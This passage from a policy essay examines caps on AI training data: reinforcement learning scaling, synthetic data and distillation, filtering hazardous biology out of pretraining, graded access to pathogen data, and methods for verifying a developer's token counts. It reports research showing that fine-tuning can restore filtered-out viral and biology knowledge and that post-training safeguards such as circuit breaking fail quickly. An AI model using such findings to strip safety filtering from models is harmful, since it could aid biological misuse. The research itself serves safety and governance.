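Part of o1's gain came from letting the model write far more before it answered. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning scales poorly. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundred times more thinking per question raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to raise the score from 20 to 80 per cent. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more compute with reinforcement learning, compared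 with about 100 times more with pretraining.

He attributes the rapid early progress to the low starting point. When reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total compute by about 9 per cent. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

The estimate is rough because it relies heavily on one company's charts, which have no numbers on the compute axis, and on a mathematics test that might not represent other skills. Ord made the estimate in October 2025. Models have continued to improve quickly since then, but developers don't publish enough to show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. If he is right, a developer could use reinforcement learning to get around a data cap for a while, but would soon need enormous amounts of compute.

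### Counting generated tokens, teachers or tasks

The most direct fix would be to count every token that a model generates for training, including rewritten web pages, new problems and attempts in reinforcement learning. But the ordinary definition of a training token excludes rejected text, so a developer could generate a million answers, keep the best thousand and have only those count toward the limit. If a regulator counted the rejected answers too, filtering, which keeps bad data out of the model, would use up more of the developer's token limit. The count would also leave out most of the value of a teacher model that only grades answers, since a grade may be a single token.

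Limiting generated data would hinder some useful work. A charity might have a model translate textbooks into a language with little written material, or a hospital might replace real patient records with invented ones to protect privacy. Developers also use generated conversations to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. If a single allowance covered all training, a company would have to give up some capability training to do more of this work, and it might well cut the safety training instead.

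A second possibility is to count the teacher's training data toward the student's total. A model that learned from Behemoth would start at 30 trillion tokens, so a developer could no longer get around a cap by using an older, bigger model as a teacher. Applied strictly, though, the rule would also count 30 trillion tokens against a researcher who had Behemoth label 500 emails and trained a spam filter on the labels. Exempting small amounts of teacher output would fix that, but a small amount may be all a developer needs. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. Regulators would also need to know how much data the teacher was trained on, which most leading companies keep secret.

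The legitimate uses of distillation are too common for a general ban to be practical. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, as Anthropic acknowledges. In July 2026, Microsoft led an open letter that defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies have signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Kratsios also supports lawful distillation, despite his accusations against Moonshot. A narrower rule could let a company use any teacher model that had stayed within the cap. This would allow ordinary compression, but academics could no longer learn from the strongest existing models.

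Regulators could instead limit the number of tasks or environments in reinforcement learning. An environment is the setting in which a model works, such as a copy of a company's software with tests that show whether a repair succeeded. A limit might slow training for office work or software engineering, where varied and realistic environments are expensive to build. But a single environment is hard to define. Chess has one set of rules and an endless supply of games, and a short program can write millions of arithmetic problems. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot had models generate environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. Given the result from Wang and colleagues, a limit on attempts would probably slow progress more than a limit on tasks, but it would also restrict the training that teaches a model to act honestly or to stop when told to.

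### Two rules on where data comes from

The AI Futures Project suggests two rules that don't involve counting tokens. AI companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. The rules belong to a plan to make these companies spend most of their compute on serving customers, and they would stop companies from turning that service into a source of training data. Without them, a company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to write synthetic data or run attempts at tasks and then send back the best results. The company could also train on the records of what its customers did.

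Both practices appear in Anthropic's September report. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which the first rule would forbid. Xiaomi put its own customers' coding sessions through Claude to produce training data, which the second would forbid. Some of those sessions contained names, contact details and company data, so the second rule would also protect privacy. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations with Claude and OpenAI's models. This arrangement might avoid both rules. If the law treated the shell as a separate company, its customers would not be MiniMax's, and if it gave MiniMax the records for free, MiniMax would not have bought them. To close this gap, a regulator would need to cover affiliates and ban obtaining such data rather than only buying it.

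The rules were not designed to support a data cap, and they would leave many ways around one. A company could still generate synthetic data on its own machines, download a free dataset written by someone else's model, or use a free model as a teacher. The rules would catch only a small part of what a full token count would. Their advantage is that it is usually easier for an auditor to determine whether a company used a forbidden source than how many tokens it used. The authors think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but they would prefer auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee.

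These rules would also have drawbacks. A ban on training with customer data would end much of what companies learn from customers' complaints and ratings. Read literally, it would also stop a company from using records of real misuse to train filters that detect fraud or weapons research. An exception for filters seems sensible, since a filter does not make the main model more capable. The ban on outside AI-generated data would affect companies that buy answers from human experts, because many of those experts probably use AI to help write their answers, and a buyer can't reliably tell which ones do.

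The paper also warns that companies might generate data before a complete pause and save it for later. The same concern applies to a cap on data. A company that expected a cap could run its best uncapped model for months beforehand to rewrite books and solve problems. If the law counted only tokens generated after it took effect, the company could train on that stockpile for years.

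## Restricting particular kinds of data

A government worried about one dangerous skill, such as making a biological weapon, could restrict the data that teaches that skill without limiting the total amount of training data. A model learns grammar and general reasoning from almost any text, but it can learn how a particular virus spreads only from the few documents that discuss it. Removing them might keep the model from learning the skill without making it much less useful. A cap on total tokens would still let a developer train on all of those documents.

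### Removing hazardous biology from a language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary text, and the others learned from text without documents on potentially dangerous biology. The experiments tested whether the filtered models were worse at anything else, and whether someone could easily teach them the missing material afterwards. The second question matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

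Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on the relevant topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass. The rest, about 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, go to a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. A leaflet about flu jabs might contain enough of the terms to reach the classifier, which would then pass it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter blog account from the research group that led the work, gives figures of about 6,000 terms and more than 400 million documents. Developers already filter text for quality, so this adds a step to an existing process. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips.

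O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much data rather than too little, so in pretraining they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, about one in 12. For one version of the model, they used the classifier in mid-training, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Even filtering by word search alone would hardly slow general progress. If a developer removed 8.4 per cent of a 15-trillion-token dataset and replaced none of it, the model's loss would rise by only about 0.001, according to the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

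O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering had at most minor effects on scores in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

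The unfiltered model also had little expertise. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50 per cent on the original test, only a little above the score from always choosing the longest answer. The result therefore shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning some facts, but it is weaker evidence about a model that would otherwise be a capable laboratory assistant.

### Putting the knowledge back

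O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

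Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still a small obstacle, since it used only one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and they expect finding good training text to be harder. The test they used and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and someone compiling truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

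The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

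This matters more as models become able to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the text, so can the person using it, and the model adds little. That seems right for questions like theirs, which they designed so that a non-expert could answer them with the abstract. The argument seems weaker for a project that combines dozens of papers, where much of the model's help would come from understanding them all.

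A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by training the model without the hazardous material and letting approved researchers connect the model to a database of that material.

### Filters at AI companies

Anthropic has tried a similar filter on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because they measure from the 25 per cent that guessing would score, and the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above that. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not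 drop significantly. When they made the filter stricter, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

A filter could pass an official accuracy test and still fail to change what a model learns. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier, judged on test documents written by a language model, took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to double-check what a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way was slightly better at the harmful questions than one trained with no filter at all. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

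OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). It is hard to know how common or thorough such filtering is. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could certainly do it but are extremely secretive about their training data.

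### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with scale, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens, which would cut a paragraph on malaria from a travel article but keep the rest.

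Removing tokens had much more effect than removing documents, and both methods had more effect on larger models. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and none in other subjects.

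These numbers probably overstate how well filtering would work on weapons-related biology, because medicine is a far larger subject. With all of medicine removed, a model has little related text from which to guess the answers. Removing a few dangerous topics while keeping the rest of medicine would be harder, and the small loss in biology suggests that the damage would fall on the most closely related legitimate subjects.

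Rathi and Radford also found that undoing token filtering took about 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning to undo the filtering, relative to their original training.

### Viral sequences in biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They treat the letters of a sequence much as a language model treats tokens, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new proteins. The developers of two of these models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, left certain viral sequences out of the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models then did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses.

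Both models have open weights, so anyone can try to train the ability back in. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on some of the excluded kinds of sequence, and its predictions on related sequences improved. But they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

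Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained the same protein model on filtered and unfiltered data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed 4.8 per cent of the entries. Performance fell on viral proteins, with larger drops in larger models, but hardly changed on other proteins. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins made only about 36 per cent of that gain, compared with 99 per cent of the unfiltered models' gain on other proteins.

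These averages hide large differences between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. A regulator who saw only the average might think that a filter protected against every virus when it made little difference for some.

Further training on the removed sequences then restored almost all the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 0.4 per cent of the compute for the original training. It cost less than $80, and less than 15 cents for the smallest models. The cost rises with model size, so restoring a much larger model could be expensive, but Maiwald and colleagues had only one training run for each model and tested only one model design. Their figures also leave out the work of finding the sequences, most of which are public.

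They put the cost of one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. They also say those runs recovered the lost performance, which doesn't match O'Brien's own account. The gap between the two projects may be partly due to their subject matter, since protein sequences come in a standard, ready-to-use format, while a language model has to learn facts scattered through many papers.

Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes another set of tests that also look for dangerous knowledge in a model that has not been retrained. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse an open biological model but does not stop them when the data is public. It also warns that language models can help people remove these safeguards. If so, the machine-learning skill needed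 for fine-tuning will be less of a barrier as coding assistants improve.

### A lower threshold for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This lower threshold resembled the reporting trigger for sensitive data that Caputo proposes, except that it still measured size in compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

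Even the lower threshold would not have covered the models that Maiwald and colleagues trained. Training the largest took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of the limit, and restoring its lost ability took less than a four-thousandth of the limit. The lower threshold also applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a general chatbot that learned from a few billion tokens of them along with trillions of tokens of ordinary text would have come under the higher threshold.

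### Graded access to new biological data

Filtering protects least when anyone can download the filtered-out data for free. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data before developers can get it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls on data from which a model is more likely to learn something dangerous.

| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
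| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with usage logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous | Screening in advance |

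For the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure environment. They would send their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, since its parameters could reveal much of what the data contains. These systems would be expensive because they would need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to pay for building them and users to help pay for running them.

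An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decisions. Unlike many existing American biosafety rules, these rules would also cover privately funded laboratories.

The proposal applies only to new data, so today's public sequences would stay public, and the experiments above show what models can already do with them. Its supporters are betting that the most dangerous abilities will need data nobody has published yet, especially measurements of what a virus does rather than records of its sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and that the levels would need revising if sequences turned out to be enough for the most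 dangerous abilities. Somewhat encouragingly, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families, which suggests that a model does not easily learn about one family from data on another.

Level 1 of the proposal covers sequences from every virus that infects an animal, plant or fungus, so someone studying a tomato virus would need managed access, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the proposal would protect only a narrow band of data and leave most of it open. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, says nobody has settled whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader range of biology.

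Axios also says that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. The summary of the *Science* version of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general call, made after a biotechnology conference, to prevent harmful uses of biological AI.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that controls could also slow the response to a new disease, though it finds the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues otherwise welcome. They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen behind a significant and ongoing outbreak. That should work once officials recognise the outbreak, but an exemption that waits for their decision could come too late in the first week or two, when a few laboratories have strange samples and nobody knows how serious they are. A rule that opened the data automatically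 and let officials close it again would avoid the delay.

### When a targeted limit works

Filtering does not remove every kind of bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained on text without toxic language were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

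A model may still need to recognise a dangerous subject in order to refuse to discuss it, and Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to do this even when tokens about the subject are removed from its training data. After refusal training, their model trained without medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

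A limit on one kind of data should therefore work when a skill depends on precise facts that appear in few documents and that a model cannot work out from other data. The facts also have to stay hard to find after training, or a user can put them back through fine-tuning or a prompt. Unpublished measurements of viruses fit both conditions well, since a model can't deduce them from first principles and producing them takes a laboratory, money and time. Published virology meets the first condition, but users can find it and give it to the model.

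Restricting data is much less suited to limiting cyber skills. This is a judgement based on how those skills are learned, since the experiments in this section all concern biology, medicine or weapons science. Attackers and defenders read the same code and the same reports of security flaws, and a programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how an intruder could use it. A filter could remove ready-made attack tools and step-by-step guides, which might hold back a small model or an unskilled user. But a model that is good at finding mistakes in programs will find many security flaws without having read about an attack. It can also practise through reinforcement learning, because a computer can check in seconds whether an attempted break-in succeeded, while there is no similarly quick check for a change to a biological virus.

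AI research is even harder to separate out. It draws on programming, statistics and mathematics, so a filter strict enough to make a model bad at AI research would also make it bad at much of the work customers pay for. A narrower filter could remove only papers and code on how to train AI models, but a company's engineers could paste the relevant paper into the prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system might deceive people or cheat in training. This could make models safer, but it would not slow AI research.

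A developer's interests also depend on which data is restricted. A company gives up very little by filtering out weapons science and wants that filter to succeed, but if it were told to filter out AI research, it would lose a tool for building its next model. Its private code and experiment records would also be the best possible replacement for the filtered data.

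## Verifying how many tokens a developer has used

Suppose a law caps each training run at 8 trillion tokens processed. The imaginary developer from the first section, whose model has 100 billion active parameters, declares exactly 8 trillion, from four passes over 2 trillion unique tokens. An inspector suspects that the run actually processed 12 trillion tokens.

The inspector needs evidence about the training run itself, because the finished model's loss isn't enough to show whether the developer used the extra 4 trillion tokens. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, those tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.005, and slightly better text could do the same.

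### Logs and dataset hashes

A program called a data loader feeds text to the model batch by batch, and its log can record which documents went into each batch. The inspector can add up the batches to get the total tokens processed, and count each document only once to get the unique tokens. At 4 million tokens per step, the declared run of 8 trillion tokens should have 2 million steps. The inspector can compare that number with the developer's other records, such as how long its chips were busy.

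A dishonest developer could edit its logs, so the inspector also needs a way to check the data itself. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. If the developer registers the hashes of its dataset before training, the inspector can later confirm that the files haven't changed and count their tokens with the reference tokeniser. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that signs hashes of the dataset and the finished model as part of the training job, though so far it handles only tables and images. FlexHEG, a more ambitious design covered in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), would add a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would keep a verifiable record of each run's compute use and the hashes of its training data.

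Registered hashes prove that the declared files haven't changed, but not that the developer trained on them or that it used no other data. The inspector also needs the files themselves. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that without access to the data, nobody can verify a developer's answer to even a much simpler question, such as whether the dataset contains a particular book. The public dataset summaries that the EU requires don't give that access.

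### Interviewing staff

An inspector could ask one engineer how many tokens were in each batch and another how many steps the run took, then multiply the answers to get the total number of tokens. Hiding a third of a run would be difficult, because the people who prepared the text, scheduled the chips and monitored the loss would all have to give the same false account.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. But their value depends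 on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Staff are also more likely to reveal that a second dataset exists than to remember whether a training run used 8 trillion tokens or 8.4 trillion.

### Proof of training data

A more direct check is to repeat some of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a procedure called proof of training data, which takes less.

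The developer hands over a transcript of the run, which consists of the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters partway through training, and developers already save them routinely. The inspector then makes several checks:

1. The inspector computes a number from the hashes of the declared data. The rules require the developer to use this number to generate both the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would change both, so the developer can't easily find a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
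2. The inspector tests whether the model learned from the declared text at the declared time. A model briefly does unusually well on text it has just seen. For each segment of the run between two checkpoints, the inspector samples 1 per cent of the text and measures how much the model's loss on it fell. If it fell no more than the loss on text kept out of training, the developer probably skipped the sampled text.
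3. The inspector measures how far the parameters moved in each segment and looks for unusual jumps.
4. The inspector retrains any suspicious segments, along with a few chosen at random. Starting from one checkpoint and using the declared data, the result should come very close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because chips introduce small rounding differences.

The loss tests add about 1.3 per cent to the compute for the original run. They require four loss calculations on 1 per cent samples, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1 ÷ 3 per cent. Choi and colleagues divided their main run into 18 segments, so retraining one segment would add another 5.6 per cent. With 1,000 segments, retraining one would add only 0.1 per cent.

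Their main experiments used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also found the short-lived memorisation in published models with up to 1 billion parameters. It was stronger in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training. The table shows the false declarations they tested and the evidence that exposed each one.

| False declaration | Evidence |
|---|---|
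| Presenting parts of two runs as one | A jump in the parameters, and no trace of the earlier text after the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No sign that the model had just seen the declared text |
| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data | Too little memorisation of the declared text |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | An unusually large change in the parameters, which retraining confirmed |

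A developer trying to get around a token cap would add undeclared data. The loss tests did not detect any of it, because an inspector can only test text that the developer hands over. The inspector would have to rely on changes in the parameters and on retraining, so enforcing a cap would take more than the estimated 1.3 per cent.

Retraining should work well for detecting a large overrun. To hide 4 trillion tokens evenly across an 8-trillion-token run, the developer would have to add 50 per cent more tokens to every segment, so retraining any one segment should expose the overrun. If the extra tokens were in a tenth of the segments, retraining 22 segments chosen at random would give a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that contained them.

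Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape detection. This is a small problem for a cap on total tokens, because exceeding an 8-trillion-token cap by 5 per cent would lower the loss by less than 0.001 in the refit. It is a much bigger problem for a limit on hazardous data, where a few documents may matter.

The procedure has other gaps. Choi and colleagues warn that combinations of false declarations, or misreported training settings, might defeat checks that work against each one separately. The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of that data during training and nobody can fix its order beforehand. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might instead check how the model generated the data, but regulators would still have to decide which reinforcement learning tokens count toward the limit.

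### Newer ways to replay a run

Choi and colleagues compare parameters after a whole segment, whereas *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, which show how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. The researchers first ran the same training honestly on different chips to measure how much rounding differences affect the gradients, then treated larger differences as signs of cheating. With the training settings held fixed, this wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The method caught every kind of false training they tried, and on a Qwen3 model it added 14.3 per cent to the compute.

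Su and colleagues also got past Choi and colleagues' method in at least one test. Their attack changed how the model behaved rather than hiding tokens, so it doesn't show that a developer could evade a cap in the same way. But it is a reason to be cautious about the method, which Choi and colleagues themselves call an opening proposal.

OVIG is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer chooses the data and settings, so it knows in advance what the training should look like. A regulator enforcing a token cap starts with only a description of the training from the developer it suspects.

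Rounding differences may be less of an obstacle in future. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieved exact replay on different types of chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2. If this worked at a much larger scale, even a slight mismatch would be evidence of a false declaration.

### Snapshots stored on chips

Replay can confirm a declared run, but it won't find one the developer never mentioned. To address this, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips keep evidence of what they have trained.

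In a large run, each chip holds part of the model's parameters. Under Shavit's scheme, built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, copy those parameters and compute a hash. The developer would keep the copy. The hash would either stay on the chip, where the developer couldn't alter it, or go to a server that inspectors trust. If inspectors later picked that chip, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to those parameters, and inspectors would replay parts of it. A developer without a matching transcript would come under suspicion.

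Inspectors don't need to check every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on many of them. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that trains for a month has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. If a company owned 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and used 314 of them at full speed for a year, it could do about 10²⁵ FLOP of forbidden training. Inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the 314. A run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use so many more chips that inspectors would need to examine only 60 a year for the same chance of finding one.

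Shavit also considers a world with 10 million faster chips. Finding a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in that world would take about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme would be best at catching the largest models, so it is less promising for enforcing a token cap, because a small model can process a lot of text with little compute. By Shavit's formula, finding a secret training run like Llama 3 8B's (15 trillion tokens) among 100,000 chips would require examining about 10,600 of them a year.

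Several parts of the scheme don't exist yet. It needs a reliable register of who owns which chips, and it needs chips with the right security features, which many chips sold by 2023 lacked. It also needs a way to recognise chips doing other work, such as climate modelling, and training transcripts that are very hard to forge. Proof of training data partly solves the forgery problem.

Snapshots and replay both uncover most violations only after they have happened. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements, therefore classes rerunning a workload as an audit. To stop a run when it reached the cap, a government would need something like Aguirre's metered licences.

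### Cryptographic proofs

Replay also requires the developer to let someone else process its private data. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. While training the model, the developer's computers would produce a mathematical certificate that every step followed the declared method and used the declared data. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the data or the model.

The hard part is producing the certificate, because the computers have to prove the arithmetic in each training step as well as do it. The table gives measured times for four systems. The time for Kaizen comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The others come from each system's own paper, including *zkDL* (2023) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025).

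| System | Tested on | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Network with 10 million parameters | One training step | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Image model with about 10 million parameters | One training step | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language models, changing only a small set of added parameters | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds |
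| zkLLMPoT | Language model with 13 billion parameters | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The declared run has 2 million steps. Proving them one after another at 15 minutes each would take 57 years, even if a step took no longer to prove for a 100-billion-parameter model than for Kaizen's small image model. At zkDL's speed, the proofs would take 23 days, but zkDL's network was one ten-thousandth the size and learned from only 64 examples at a time. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving every step is impractical for large language models with current techniques.

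Their own system avoids the problem by proving a finished model's loss instead. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. This would be useful for a limit on measured loss, but it doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on, since many combinations of model size, data and method give the same loss.

Akgül and colleagues describe the system closest to a cryptographic token cap. It keeps a running count of how much data the developer uses from each source and proves that the count stays within a quota. However, the paper includes unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so its results need independent confirmation. It also covers only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

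### Working back from compute

An inspector who can't see the data could start with the chips. Rearranging the formula from the first section gives

D ≈ C ÷ (6 × N)

For the declared run, dividing 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6 × 10¹¹ gives 8 trillion tokens, which matches the developer's figure. But the result depends heavily on N, the number of active parameters. The next table applies the formula to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

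| Active parameters | Tokens that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could process |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 8,300 trillion |
| 100 billion | 830 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 5 trillion | 17 trillion |

A compute meter therefore limits tokens only if the inspector also knows the number of active parameters. The same is true under much stricter compute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a draft agreement with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion on 17 trillion.

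To hide tokens, a developer would have to overstate the model's size, and the inspector could catch this by examining the finished model and its code. If the model grew during training, the inspector would also need its size at each stage. The inspector would need access to the model but not to the training data, which makes these checks easier for a developer to accept.

Measuring the compute is harder. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips may use anywhere from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their capacity, so the number of chips and the hours they ran give only an upper limit on the compute used. Power readings help, but the relationship between power and useful arithmetic is complicated. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws to check what its owner says it is doing.

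Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips actually did 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the imaginary developer's chips did the same, a perfect meter would read 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the formula would give 12 trillion tokens. An honest developer that repeated calculations would produce the same reading as a dishonest one that processed 12 trillion tokens without repeating any. The inspector could tell them apart by reading the training code and replaying a short segment of the training run to see how much arithmetic each token takes.

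Even an exact count of tokens processed doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, so the compute check can't enforce a cap on unique tokens.

The check works best for ruling out large violations. Data centre operators could add up all their declared and verified work and compare the total with the most their chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips could not also have done a large secret training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of accounting as moderately feasible and estimates that it could be ready within a year.

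### Testing the finished model

If the developer refuses access to its records, an inspector might try to infer the training data from the model's answers. A membership inference test estimates whether a particular document was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts the document's words unusually well.

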